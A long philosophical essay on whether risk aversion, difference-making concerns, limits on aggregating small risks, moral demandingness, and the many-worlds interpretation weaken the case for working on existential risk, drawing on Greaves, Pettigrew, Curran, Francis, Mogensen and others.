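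Benevolent people can also fail together because they have false beliefs about one another's plans, or because they disagree about the probabilities. Greaves and colleagues argue that the coin case is different, because both people know all the facts and could discuss them on the phone, yet each would still play safe. If people shared the same values and probabilities and maximised expected value, there would always be a best plan that none of them had a reason to abandon. Greaves and colleagues therefore blame the failure on each person caring too much about which lives are hers. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, since somebody could deny that benevolence has to avoid such failures.

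A dislike of unclear probabilities can have the same result. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black, another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, and one ball will be drawn from each. Two people each choose an urn. One wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves ten lives with the known urn and 11 with the unknown one. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so they save 11 lives for certain. If both choose the known urn, they save ten. Many people avoid work on existential risk because nobody knows its chances of success, but humanity faces those unclear chances whether or not they take part.

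### Everybody's efforts bear on the same event

These examples only partly apply to existential risk. The 1,000 gamblers do well because their gambles are independent, so some of them are almost certain to succeed. People who work on existential risk are all trying to prevent the same event. If 100,000 of them lower the risk from 20% to 15%, and never do any harm, together they have only a one-in-20 chance of preventing a catastrophe, so in 950 of the 1,000 futures their work makes no difference to whether one happens.

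So a whole group can also be averse to risk in its impact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 100,000 could instead save 1,000 lives with bed nets over a career, for a certain total of 100 million. Their work on existential risk would have a one-in-20 chance of saving all 8.3 billion people alive, or 415 million in expectation. By the square-root rule, the certain 100 million is worth 10,000 and the gamble about 4,600, so the group would choose bed nets.

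With milder aversion, the members and the group disagree. If we raise the number of lives to the power of 0.8 instead of taking the square root, the group would choose existential risk, but each member thinking only of their own impact would still choose bed nets. Even then, humanity survives anyway in most futures, and the people who chose bed nets will have done more good. This differs from the coin case, where both people can see that playing safe will save fewer lives.

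Greaves and colleagues point out that people can avoid collective defeat by being risk-averse about what their group achieves instead of what each achieves alone. But they would need a reason not to widen the group, and if it includes everybody, they are close to simply caring how the world goes. For existential risk, widening the group raises the chance of making the difference from one in two million to one in 20. That will satisfy some people, but not those who want to be nearly certain of making a difference.

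### Reasons to care about one's own effect

To decide whether such people are being reasonable, we need to know what they count as a difference. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* asks whether work on existential risk is valuable only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or also if it lowers the probability of one. In two of its three models of difference-making risk aversion, including one that the researcher Hayley Clatterbuck helped to create, only averting a catastrophe counts.

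If lowering the probability of catastrophe counts as making a difference, somebody who removes half a microdoom of risk has certainly made one and needn't be nervous about whether she did. This argument is more convincing if the risk is a physical chance than if it only describes our ignorance. Either way, she can be only as certain that she made a difference as she is of the estimate that her work lowers the risk at all.

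A practical reason to focus on one's own effect is that people usually know much more about it than about the total value of the world. A donor can estimate what bed nets achieve without knowing how much happiness the universe contains, which nobody can estimate. Looking after the part one understands might produce better results overall, as it often does when parents look after their own children. But this is a rule of thumb for doing good, and people should drop it where it fails. It fails for Option A in the coin example, because the person knows what will happen if she does nothing and ignores that knowledge.

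Other defences hold that making a difference is valuable in itself. Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people with these preferences want their lives to be meaningful. Someone who gives to a malaria charity can say that children are alive because of her, while someone who gives to prevent extinction will probably have made a sacrifice for nothing. But Greaves and colleagues doubt that this desire is coherent in people who seek meaning through benevolence. If choosing the surer way to make a difference is worse for the world, it is hard to see why it should make a benevolent life more meaningful.

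That reply doesn't work against everyone. A person may want to have helped somebody in the same way she may want to have written a good novel, without thinking of this desire as a form of benevolence. People also object to other people's futile efforts, and that objection has nothing to do with the meaning of the objectors' own lives. Imagine a philanthropist who stops feeding malnourished children and spends the money helping farmed insects, although she thinks there is only a 1% chance that insects can feel anything. Many people would protest that she is almost certainly wasting millions of dollars, even if there are so many insects that the expected value is higher. But it is hard to know why they would protest. They may just object to her taking food away from children, or they may not really believe the expected-value calculation.

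We also ordinarily judge people partly by results. Of two equally drunk drivers, we blame the one who hits a child more than the one who gets home safely, and we praise a successful rescuer more than an unsuccessful one. So perhaps it is good to be the actual cause of something good, and sensible to want a high chance of being one. But Jacinta is also the actual cause of a rescue. A defender could reply that being a cause is worth something only if the person also made the good result more likely. Another possible reply is that what matters is for *somebody* to make the difference, but this gives nobody a reason to prefer that it be them.

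It might also matter that things get better over time. Many people think a life that starts badly and ends happily is better than one with the same total happiness in the reverse order. But improving on the past differs from improving on what would have happened otherwise, and a world that gets better without anybody's help has improved just as much. So this is a reason to care about the direction the world is going, not about one's own part in it.

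The desire to have been an actual cause of a good outcome seems the most robust of these defences, since people plainly have it and don't have to justify it as benevolence. It gives them a personal reason to prefer work that is more likely to succeed, which they can weigh against the larger expected benefit of other work.

### Changing the comparison

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is quite sympathetic to difference-making risk aversion but thinks the usual version treats doing nothing as special without a good reason. The usual version also tends to recommend doing nothing. Almost anything a person does will cause a tornado in some futures and prevent one in others. Even if the chances are equal, someone who dislikes losses more than she likes gains will give more weight to the tornadoes she might cause, and this counts against acting. For her, the harms and benefits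 don't cancel out as they did in the earlier picture of 1,000 futures.

St Jules considers several repairs, which solve different parts of the problem:

- **Shrink large losses as well as large gains.** The tornado a person causes and the tornado she prevents then cancel out, so she is no longer paralysed. But she may still choose option A in the coin example, because B's gain of 17 shrinks more than its loss of 3.
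- **Sort the outcomes before comparing them.** Doing nothing leads to 0 or 10, A to 6 or 16, and B to 7 or 17. Comparing worst with worst and best with best, A adds 6 each time and B adds 7, so B wins. This respects stochastic dominance, but it no longer measures what her action would actually change.
- **Stop using inaction as the baseline.** She could compare each option with a random choice, or with every other option in turn. Whether she prefers one option to another may then depend on what else is available.

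Sorting the futures also changes how existential risk work looks. The earlier treaty averts 11 catastrophes and causes ten, but after sorting, only one improvement remains. The person no longer has to worry about the ten disasters, though she still has only a one-in-1,000 chance of making the difference.

Changing the baseline can reverse her choice. St Jules compares saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. If the baseline is doing nothing, a risk-averse person prefers to save the one life. If the baseline is taking the gamble, saving the one life instead has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving 999,999 more people dead, and she may find that intolerable. Someone who already works on pandemic prevention could think about quitting this way. Her work will probably turn out to be unnecessary, but if it doesn't, leaving would be the worst thing she ever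 did. A newcomer deciding whether to join faces the same facts but starts from a different baseline.

### Aversion to risk in how the world goes

A person who doesn't care about her own impact may still be averse to risk in how well the world goes. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of such aversion. Expected value can be calculated by starting from the value of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by the probability *p* of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory replaces *p* with *R*(*p*), where the function *R* represents a person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) is less than *p*, improvements that might not happen count for less, so the worst outcomes matter more.

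Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher who can see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. If *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the gamble is worth about 35 species to her, so she takes the 49. The same function makes a reduction in existential risk more valuable than it is under ordinary expected value. If survival is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, lowering the risk from 20% to 19.9% raises the value of the future from about 71.55 to 71.69, a gain of 0.13 rather than 0.1.

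That supports what Greaves said in the interview, but it assumes that catastrophe is the worst thing that can happen. Pettigrew thinks a long future full of suffering would be far worse than extinction, and that efforts to secure a long happy future will also make a long miserable one slightly more likely. He considers four futures and a donation to a charity that works for a long happy one. The last column is in units of one ten-billionth.

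| Future | Value | Probability without the donation | Change from the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and very happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | about 99.9% | +2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | −6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +1 |

The donation has a positive expected value, because it adds three times as much probability to the blissful future as to the miserable one. But someone with the birdwatcher's attitude treats the one-in-a-million chance of the blissful future as if it were one in a billion. At these probabilities, a small increase in the chance of misery matters about 1,000 times as much to her as an equal increase in the chance of bliss, so she should refuse to donate. Pettigrew calculates that she should even prefer an imaginary charity that works for a painless end to humanity,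 since it makes the miserable future less likely.

He states the result for exponents above 1.5, but on his figures it also holds at 1.1. An exponent of 1.1 represents only slight risk aversion, like that of a birdwatcher who would rather see 47 species for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

The result depends heavily on the last column. Only about one in a billion of the futures that survive without the donation is long and miserable, compared with one in six of those that the donation rescues from extinction. If the rescued futures were representative of surviving ones, nearly all would be mediocre or short but good, and the same risk-averse person should donate. Pettigrew supports his assumption by analogy with virologists who create dangerous viruses to prepare for them. The analogy is a fair warning about some projects, but it doesn't show that misery would follow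 so often.

But his critics can't dismiss his argument entirely, because his miserable future is so bad that a much smaller share of such futures would justify refusing. If there are three very happy rescued futures for every miserable one and the rest are mediocre, the birdwatcher should refuse once about one in a million is miserable. Nobody can estimate such a share with any confidence.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

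Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply even to people who aren't risk-averse. He imagines eight hikers roped together, whose leader has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would take the risk and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, and concludes that when a choice could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give more weight to the cautious. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, a donor who isn't risk-averse may still have to choose as if they were. A commenter on Pettigrew's forum post, *Longtermism, risk and extinction*, accepted his conclusion for people who are sufficiently risk-averse but not for others.

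Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) explain the hikers case differently in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. They say the leader should turn back because she would otherwise expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know how cautious the patient generally is. On Pettigrew's view, the doctor might have to refuse in case the patient is risk-averse.

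They also argue that his rule breaks down when our choices determine who will exist. Suppose a child you have now would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child born ten years later would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up to love risk. If you have the first child, the only person affected would have wanted you to wait. If you wait, the only person affected would have wanted you to gamble. Whichever you do, the rule implies you should have done the other. This problem is hard to avoid because policies that affect extinction change the identity of nearly everyone in the future.

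These objections don't defeat the argument for people who are themselves risk-averse, unless Buchak's theory is flawed. Pettigrew considers an objection that resembles collective defeat. The birdwatcher plans two trips, and on each she can see 49 species for certain or gamble on seeing 100. One gamble succeeds if the migration has started, and the other if it hasn't. Taking the safe option both times gives her 98 species, while gambling both times gives her exactly 100. Pettigrew replies that if the birdwatcher knows about both trips in advance, she will plan them together and take both gambles. She can do this because all the birds count towards one total, whereas the two people betting on the coin play safe because each keeps a separate total.

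Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a stranger consequence. In their example, there is a 30% chance that civilisation will always become a nightmare, here and on a nearby planet, and a 70% chance that it will become a utopia in both places. A sufficiently risk-averse person prefers extinction to this gamble. Humanity could end itself now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. If the gamble is unacceptable, waiting should be better, since it might spare two planets instead of one. But if a utopia is worth 100, a nightmare −100, and *R*(*p*) = *p*², extinction now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. On this theory, a useful new ability can therefore look like a disadvantage, even when nobody has to use it.

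Many readers will take the conclusion as proof that one of the argument's assumptions is false. Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to infer in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), a later version of the paper.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that even somebody who accepts Buchak's theory and Pettigrew's probabilities would do better to try to prevent the miserable futures directly, for instance by making permanent totalitarianism less likely, than to work towards extinction. However risk-averse she is, shifting a given amount of probability from misery to a decent future is better than shifting it to extinction. They also doubt that a painless end is achievable. Voluntary extinction would need everybody to stop having children, and trying to bring it about violently would cause wars and disasters that could leave the survivors in a miserable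 world.

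## What the total value at stake can ask of one person

If an action lowers the risk of human extinction by one microdoom, or one in a million, each of the 8.3 billion people alive has a one-in-a-million better chance of surviving. Suppose the money this takes could instead save 8,000 identified people who will otherwise certainly die. Lowering the risk saves 8,300 lives in expectation, so anyone who only adds up expected lives should choose it. The margin is 300 lives if only people now alive count, and far larger if trillions of future people might count too. But nobody now alive gains more than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving from the lower risk, while each of the 8,000 would gain the rest of their life. Since no one person receives the total benefit, it isn't obvious why the total should give anyone a reason to act.

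### Comparing people one at a time

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a bystander who sees an unconscious man on a railway track. She can save him by pulling a lever to stop an approaching driverless train, but this will make every passenger somewhat late. It seems wrong to let the train kill him, even if it carries so many passengers that their delays would add up to a greater total harm than his death. A common explanation is that no passenger suffers the total harm, and each passenger's delay is a much smaller harm than the man's death.

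Philosophers who accept this explanation hold one of two views. On the strict view, we compare claims in pairs and help the person with the strongest claim. On the more moderate view, partial aggregation, lesser claims can add up if each is serious enough to be *relevant* to the strongest competing claim. Saving ten people from quadriplegia can then outweigh saving one from death, but sparing any number of people a delay cannot.

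On the strict view, the 8,000 people take priority over the microdoom, and so would any one of them alone. A vast future population doesn't change this, because adding another trillion tiny claims doesn't make any single claim stronger. Curran assumes that future people have claims just as living people do. That assumption is generous to the case for reducing extinction risk, since people who never exist can't have a complaint about not existing.

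Partial aggregation leaves open whether a one-in-a-million risk of death is relevant to a certain death. Curran adapts a test from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, on which a smaller burden is relevant to a larger one only if someone could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare another person the larger one. In one example, Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. There is a tiny chance that a car will kill him if he crosses, but it would still be wrong not to cross. By this test, tiny risks of death are not relevant to near-certain death, so the 8,000 again take priority.

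The test is less clear for larger reductions. The fall from 20% to 19.9% lowers each person's risk by one in 1,000, and Harry might reasonably hesitate to run a risk of that size for a stranger. If 100,000 people together lower the risk from 20% to 15%, everyone's risk falls by one in 20, and few people would blame Harry for refusing to run that risk. So the claims in favour of the whole effort may be relevant even if the claims in favour of one person's contribution aren't.

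### Fifty deaths that nobody expects

Curran's main example is a philanthropist called Arthur, who can either pay for a treatment that will save ten patients or fund research on AI security. The research would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills a country's 100 million people from one in a million to five in ten million. It would therefore save 50 lives in expectation.

This catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, and Arthur is almost certain that the research will save nobody. He therefore can't justify it by appealing to the likely outcome instead of each citizen's prospects. He could do so if the citizens' risks were independent, because about 100 of them would die without the research and about 50 with it. He could then tell the patients that he was saving 50 other people, even though nobody knew which 50. Since the risks are not independent, Curran counts 100 million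 claims against death, discounts each by 99.99995%, and concludes that the ten patients still have much stronger claims.

Curran argues that the claims are weak because the reduction in risk is small, even though existential risk may be far higher than one in a million to begin with. A fall from 20% to 19.9999% gives each person the same one-in-a-million improvement as a fall from one in a million to zero. She allows that people in greater danger might have a somewhat stronger claim to that improvement.

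In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a case that makes her argument look much less attractive. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city's 10 million people. The government can either remove the danger with an engineering project or pay for the treatment that a patient called Donald needs to survive. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet the argument about Arthur seems to favour treating Donald, which Curran agrees is hard to accept.

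Her solution is to judge whole programmes. A government that prepares for many natural disasters can expect to save lives eventually, because evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings work and disasters do happen. She doubts that existential risk work can qualify in the same way, since making success nearly certain would take an impractical number of projects. But she thinks a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives shouldn't be ruled out, and it may qualify under partial aggregation. Judging whole programmes also has the problem that a useless project could be justified just by being part of a good programme.

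If a 70% chance is enough, a 5% chance might be too, so much depends on what everyone working on existential risk can achieve together. The case for pandemic preparedness is easier to make, because a government can expect its precautions to save somebody from an ordinary pandemic.

### The case for counting small risks

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, accepts partial aggregation but rejects this treatment of risk. In the central example, 100 Texans face certain death, and eight million New Yorkers face a one-in-10,000 chance of all being killed. We can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, and removing the risk would save 800 lives in expectation.

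The argument begins with a different case. A lottery will pick 800 of the eight million New Yorkers at random to die, and we can save either them or a Californian called Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, but it would be absurd to save Ted instead of 800 people. Claims against a one-in-10,000 risk of death must therefore be relevant to a claim against certain death. Now suppose the New Yorkers will either all die or all live, with the same one-in-10,000 risk for each. A person's claim shouldn't get weaker because her neighbours would die at the same time. The New Yorkers' claims are therefore still relevant, and together they outweigh the Texans'.

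This is a strong objection to Curran's distinction between independent and shared risks. She can answer that Arthur owes the patients an honest account of whom he expects to save, and that he expects to save nobody. But a mayor who makes the volcano safe also expects to save nobody, and we don't think she has wronged Donald. If we count small risks as Francis suggests, the 8.3 billion claims in favour of the microdoom narrowly outweigh the 8,000.

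However, counting small risks has an unwelcome consequence. Norcross (1998) points out that most people think one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and that those risks are better than the same people each having a moderate headache for a day. It seems to follow that one death is better than five million headaches, the kind of conclusion the case of the train was meant to rule out.

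Francis avoids it by distinguishing two kinds of strength. A claim against a small risk of death is strong enough to count alongside a claim against certain death, but not strong enough to make claims against headaches irrelevant. Preferences can then form a circle, with one death preferred to the risks, the risks to the headaches, and the headaches to the death. Francis notes that partial aggregation leads to circles even when no risk is involved. That is hardly reassuring, because a similar circle counted against ignoring small probabilities.

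The proposal also implies that we should sometimes prevent a great many migraines rather than the death of one Californian picked at random. Francis defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment. On a rough estimate, pollution from making the systems kills 100 to 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should do without them. If making them instead killed several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger.

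Someone who can't accept the circular rankings can give up partial aggregation and add up all harms, even headaches. People who keep the strict view have to leave the city at risk from the volcano. Both options are uncomfortable, but most people's judgements about lotteries and volcanoes suggest that small risks to many people do add up to a serious reason to act.

### How much that reason can demand

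People might have a reason to reduce existential risk and still be free to do something else with their lives. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a *prerogative* that allows each of us to give our own interests more weight than a stranger's. In the simplest version, we multiply our own welfare by some number *k*, and morality can require a sacrifice only if the benefit to other people is more than *k* times our own loss. With *k* = 100, nobody has to give up her life to save fewer than 100 others.

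In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that astronomical stakes outweigh any sensible value of *k*, the weight a person gives her own life relative to a stranger's. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, an absolute reduction in existential risk of 10^−8 is worth a hundred million lives. A person may therefore refuse to die for a slightly larger reduction only if she values her own life more than a hundred million times as much as a stranger's. On Bostrom's more expansive estimate, which allows for space settlement and digital minds, even a reduction of 10^−20 is worth about 10^20 lives.

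Accepting an enormous *k* would also limit what morality can require in ordinary rescues. Morality can't require someone with a given *k* to accept a risk of death greater than *n*/*k* to save *n* people for certain. If driving 500 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, a person with a *k* of a hundred million could refuse to drive more than five miles to save a stranger. With a *k* of 10^20, she could refuse to drive 80 yards to save everyone alive.

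These figures depend on Bostrom's estimates of the future. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, the reduction of 10^−8 is worth only 50 lives, so she may decline to die for it if *k* is above 50. But excusing her from a career can require a large *k* even if we count only people now alive. A career worth 16 microdooms, as on the logarithmic curve, saves about 133,000 present lives in expectation. If the work would reduce the value of her own life by a tenth, she may decline only if *k* is above 1.3 million. At the lowest career estimate, 0.01 microdooms, *k* would have to be above about 830.

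A natural alternative is that nobody has to do more than a fair share, but Mogensen argues that this doesn't work for the far future. In the case of global poverty, each person would have to give up fairly little if everyone who could help did so, and some philosophers conclude that others' failure to help shouldn't increase our own burden. With the far future, the demands on us go up if later generations also do their part, because humanity will then probably last longer and reducing the risk now is worth more. The carelessness of earlier generations doesn't excuse us either, since the usual argument for fair shares is that other people's duties remain theirs to fulfil, and the dead can't fulfil any.

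He illustrates the point with a simple economic model in which everyone in a generation is equally rich, everyone does their share, and there is no emergency. If savings earn 4% and the risk of extinction is 0.1% per period, people who give every generation's welfare equal weight should save about 97.5% of what they produce. This assumes that a 1% rise in consumption is worth as much to the rich as to the poor.

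Mogensen calls the existing fair-share theories "toothless" here, which seems too strong for existential risk. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost each American about $120 a year, which is not a heavy burden. But this objection to Mogensen works only if useful opportunities run out at around that level of spending. If more money would keep lowering the risk, people who count astronomical numbers of future lives would have to keep paying.

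Defenders of a demanding morality often reply that a lenient one is hard on the poor, who go hungry while the rich keep their money. Mogensen thinks this reply also fails here. Most of the people who would live in a safer future would otherwise never exist, so a lenient morality doesn't make them worse off, and following the demanding one would divert help from people who are poor today. He is therefore inclined to find utilitarianism less plausible.

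Another way to limit the demands is to cap the total sacrifice, so that nobody has to give more than, say, a tenth of her income or a few years of her career, however much is at stake. But a rigid cap would let somebody refuse to exceed it even to save all of humanity for certain. We could make an exception for sure rescues and keep the cap for long shots, but then we would be treating small probabilities as special after all. A cap limits only what people must do, and they would still have a good reason to do more.

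### Accepting the calculation and feeling nothing

Someone might accept that the microdoom is worth more than the 8,000 lives and feel nothing about it. In 1979, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by reasoning soundly from what she already cares about. Such reasons are called *internal* reasons. On his view, a person can want to do something and have no reason to do it. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to mix the contents of a bottle with tonic and drink it if the bottle contains petrol, even if he believes it's gin. People can also have reasons they haven't noticed.

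Most people who feel nothing about a microdoom probably have an internal reason to care about it. They would rescue a drowning child, and they hope their own children will grow old. To get from these concerns to caring about a microdoom, they need arithmetic and some imagination, and Williams counted imagination as part of deliberation. He would say a person who really cares about nobody else has no reason to help, although we can still call her callous.

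Several philosophers rejected this conclusion. Derek Parfit held that facts give us reasons whether or not we care about them. He imagined a man who doesn't mind what he will suffer on any future Tuesday, and thought the man plainly has a reason to avoid agony on Tuesdays. Christine Korsgaard agreed with Williams that reasons must be able to move rational people, but pointed out that this doesn't tell us what rationality requires. If it requires concern for others, the callous person has a reason and is irrational to ignore it. John McDowell suggested that someone might need a change of outlook, something like a conversion, to see a reason that was there all along. Williams thought that telling unmoved people they had such reasons was largely bluff.

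Both sides of the dispute can agree that someone who feels numb about the figures has a reason, so the dispute matters less for that person than for someone who cares about nobody. The harder case is a person who cares deeply about individuals but not about small changes in everybody's prospects. She may have thought the calculation through and believe, as Curran does, that different people's claims can't be added together. The argument then has to be about aggregation rather than her feelings.

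Numbness alone is poor evidence against the calculation, because most of us feel numb about a probability of one in a million whether the calculation is correct or mistaken. Discomfort at leaving 8,000 named people to die is better evidence, because it responds to a feature of the choice that might matter morally. The discomfort could still be mistaken, but a moral theory should be able to explain it.

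Numbness doesn't have to be a defect either. A donor who does the arithmetic, sets up a monthly payment and never thinks about it again has enough motivation, and guilt or exhaustion wouldn't make her payments more effective. Something has gone wrong if someone believes she ought, all things considered, to give and still doesn't, as when people fail to see a doctor about a worrying symptom. But she can accept that giving would make the world better without believing she ought to give, because she may also think morality permits her not to.

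### Is Alex selfish?

In an online discussion among effective altruists, someone described an imaginary donor called Alex, who expects to give away $1 million over a lifetime. At $4,000 per life, the money would save 250 people through poverty charities. Alex thinks spending it on existential risk would be equivalent to saving 2,500 lives in expectation, but would probably change nothing. Alex finds the more certain good much more motivating, and so gives to the poverty charities. The person who invented Alex had mostly made the same choice, and wondered whether it was selfish, perhaps even a kind of moral narcissism.

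Choosing to fight poverty rather than reduce existential risk isn't selfish in the ordinary sense, because Alex gives away the million either way. For the same reason, a prerogative does little to excuse the choice. It might allow Alex to keep the money, but giving it to reduce existential risk is no greater financial sacrifice than giving it to fight poverty.

Appealing to individual claims would be a better defence of Alex's choice. If the 2,500 lives all belong to people alive today, Alex's million would lower each living person's risk of death by about one in 3.3 million. Poverty charities don't usually save identified people either, since nobody knows which children would have died without a bed net. But if one in every thousand children who receive nets would otherwise die, a net lowers each child's risk by one in 1,000, more than 3,000 times as much. On Curran's view, this difference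 could justify Alex's choice, though on Francis's view the 2,500 lives would still outweigh the 250.

Alex doesn't argue this way. Alex accepts that future lives matter as much as present ones, but chooses the poverty charities to be surer of having an effect. This preference is called difference-making risk aversion. One commenter suggested it is healthy for some donors to back long shots while others support work with measurable results. That may be true of donors as a group, but Alex has already estimated that another million would do ten times as much good if it went to reducing existential risk.

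We can find out what Alex wants by imagining a swap. Another donor is about to give $1 million to reduce existential risk, and offers to fund the poverty charities instead if Alex will fund the work on risk. Each cause would receive as much as before. If Alex cares only about the children, Alex should not mind the swap. If Alex would refuse, Alex partly wants to be the person who saves them. Many generous people have this wish, and it is a mild fault in somebody who gives away $1 million. But by Alex's own figures, acting on it means 2,250 fewer lives saved in expectation.

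## If every outcome happens in some branch of reality

If there is only one outcome, a person who helps lower existential risk from 20% to 19.9% will probably never change it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, there are many outcomes, and humanity survives in some but not others. Some people infer that nobody's efforts matter, since everything that can happen will happen anyway. Others infer that anyone who makes catastrophe less likely is certain to make a difference.

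Physicists can describe a particle as being in a combination of states, such as spin up and spin down, each with a number called an amplitude. In the textbook theory, a measurement leaves only one of these states, and the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that every state remains. The measuring device and the person who reads it become part of the combination, so one version of her sees spin up and another sees spin down. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, explains that this needs no new physics. A process called decoherence stops the two versions from interfering with each other, and each then has its own branch of reality. A branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude, which the textbook theory treats as a probability. When a branch divides, the weights of the new branches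 add up to the weight of the original.

People who work on existential risk often talk about "worlds where the problem turns out to be easy", by which they usually mean possibilities rather than branches. A problem that turns out to be hard is probably hard in nearly every branch that descends from today, so the many-worlds interpretation doesn't guarantee that the future goes well in a decent share of branches.

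### Saving only our corner

In *If physics is many-worlds, does ethics matter?*, Griffes (2019) asked how anyone could have an unselfish reason to improve the world if everything that could happen is happening somewhere. He might want to live in a part of reality where things go well, but that would be self-interest, and the bad outcomes would still occur elsewhere. He wrote that people who try to save the world are "really just working to save our corner of it".

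Griffes assumed that for every decision he had made, another version of him had chosen differently. Several commenters doubted this, because branches form when quantum events have large-scale effects, and making a decision is not obviously such an event. If a person prefers one option, most of her versions will probably choose it. Quantum noise in the brain might tip a very close decision, but a researcher who joins a pandemic programme for good reasons doesn't create an equally weighted branch in which she refuses.

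A separate worry is that we can't affect some branches. Griffes quotes Yudkowsky's advice to treat every world outside one's own future as part of a "generalized past". Horrible things happened in the twelfth century, and nobody today is responsible for preventing them. Griffes found this deflating, but the advice excludes only the branches that have already separated from ours. The many branches that will descend from the present moment are still in our future, and what we do now can affect any of them. Lowering the risk changes how much of that future goes well. The motive isn't selfish, since nobody can move to a better branch and most of the people who benefit are strangers.

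One commenter pointed out that we can't save everyone even in a single world, and that hearing about more people we can't help shouldn't change our reasons for helping those we can. That seems right about rescuing people, though perhaps not about creating them. Yudkowsky recalled that believing in a very large universe had converted him to average utilitarianism, the view that the average quality of lives matters and their number doesn't. If plenty of people exist elsewhere, adding more may seem less urgent. Anyone who agrees has less reason to give weight to the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent, but the 8.3 billion people already alive would matter as much as before.

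Griffes later said his main worry was that the set of branches is fixed and "can't be altered from the inside". He agreed that this might be a question about determinism. In many-worlds, the present state of the universe determines every later branch and its weight, but partly through people's decisions. If an engineer finds and repairs a crack in a bridge, the bridge stands because of her work, even if it was determined long ago that she would do it. In the same way, if someone working on existential risk had decided not to, the weights would have been different.

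Some people will still feel that ethics requires more than one possible future for reality as a whole. Vinding replies in *Ontological Possibilities and the Meaningfulness of Ethics* that being more than about 99.9% sure that no such alternatives exist would be overconfident, and that we lose nothing by trying if they don't exist. This is a wager on a small probability, but one in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's threshold for ignoring a chance.

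The philosopher Huw Price raises a harder problem in a footnote to his paper on decisions in many-worlds. Whatever a person decides to do, there is a small chance that something will stop her. In many-worlds, some of her successors will therefore do it and others won't, whichever way she decides. Her decision does determine whether the successors who do it have 99.9% of the weight or 0.1%, but this solves the problem only if weight matters.

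### Multiplying value by weight

Greaves proposes that a rational person should care about her future successors in proportion to the weights of their branches. Greaves calls these degrees of concern a *caring measure*. It takes the place of probability in the person's decisions, even if she knows exactly what will happen. In Greaves's example, a person who hates olives must decide whether to sign a form before a quantum measurement. If she signs, the successor who sees spin up must eat olives and the one who sees spin down gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, nobody eats anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1 to her, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the spin-down branch has 60% of the weight, signing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she should sign.

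We can answer Griffes with the same calculation. If the 20% risk is a branch weight, moving 0.1% of the weight from catastrophe to survival raises the value of the future from 80 to 80.1, as it would in a single world. If the 20% partly reflects ignorance about facts that are the same in every branch, we can average over the possible weights and get the same result.

In another essay, *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding uses this equivalence to argue against the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks that believers in many-worlds should drive ultracautiously because every motorist injures people in some branches. Vinding replies that extreme caution also does harm by making people less effective at preventing suffering. He thinks the sensible aim is to reduce expected suffering, as it would be if there were only one world.

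Why weight should matter is less clear. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, points out that we normally give little thought to an unlikely victim because we are fairly confident that he will never exist. If many-worlds is true, he does exist, and his pain is real even if his branch has low weight. Price imagines that he has lost his right leg to a shark, and a clinic offers to copy his body, take the leg from the copy and attach it to him. The copy will wake up in another ward without that leg. Price is uneasy about this, and no less uneasy if the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

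He suggests that choosing between sets of branches is more like dividing goods among a group than like taking a risk. We might refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum for the sake of small gains to others. *Everett's Missing Postulate and the Born Rule* (2019) objects that branches are isolated from one another, so a rational person will value what happens in each one independently. This isn't convincing, because a parent can care about fairness between children who never meet.

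Fairness gives no reason to oppose a lower risk, however, since moving weight from catastrophe to survival doesn't sacrifice one branch for another. The greater threat comes from another view Price considers, on which every outcome that occurs has the same sort of claim on us regardless of its weight. Humanity survives in some branches and dies out in others whether the risk is 20% or 19.9%, so somebody who ignores weight would have no reason to prefer the lower figure, or to take ordinary precautions such as wearing a seatbelt.

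Greaves doesn't claim to prove that this is irrational. David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to derive the caring measure from general principles of rational choice, but she thinks their proof needs an assumption that someone who counts branches could reasonably reject. She is willing to accept as a basic principle that we should care about branches in proportion to their weight, much as we accept that people should care about their own futures.

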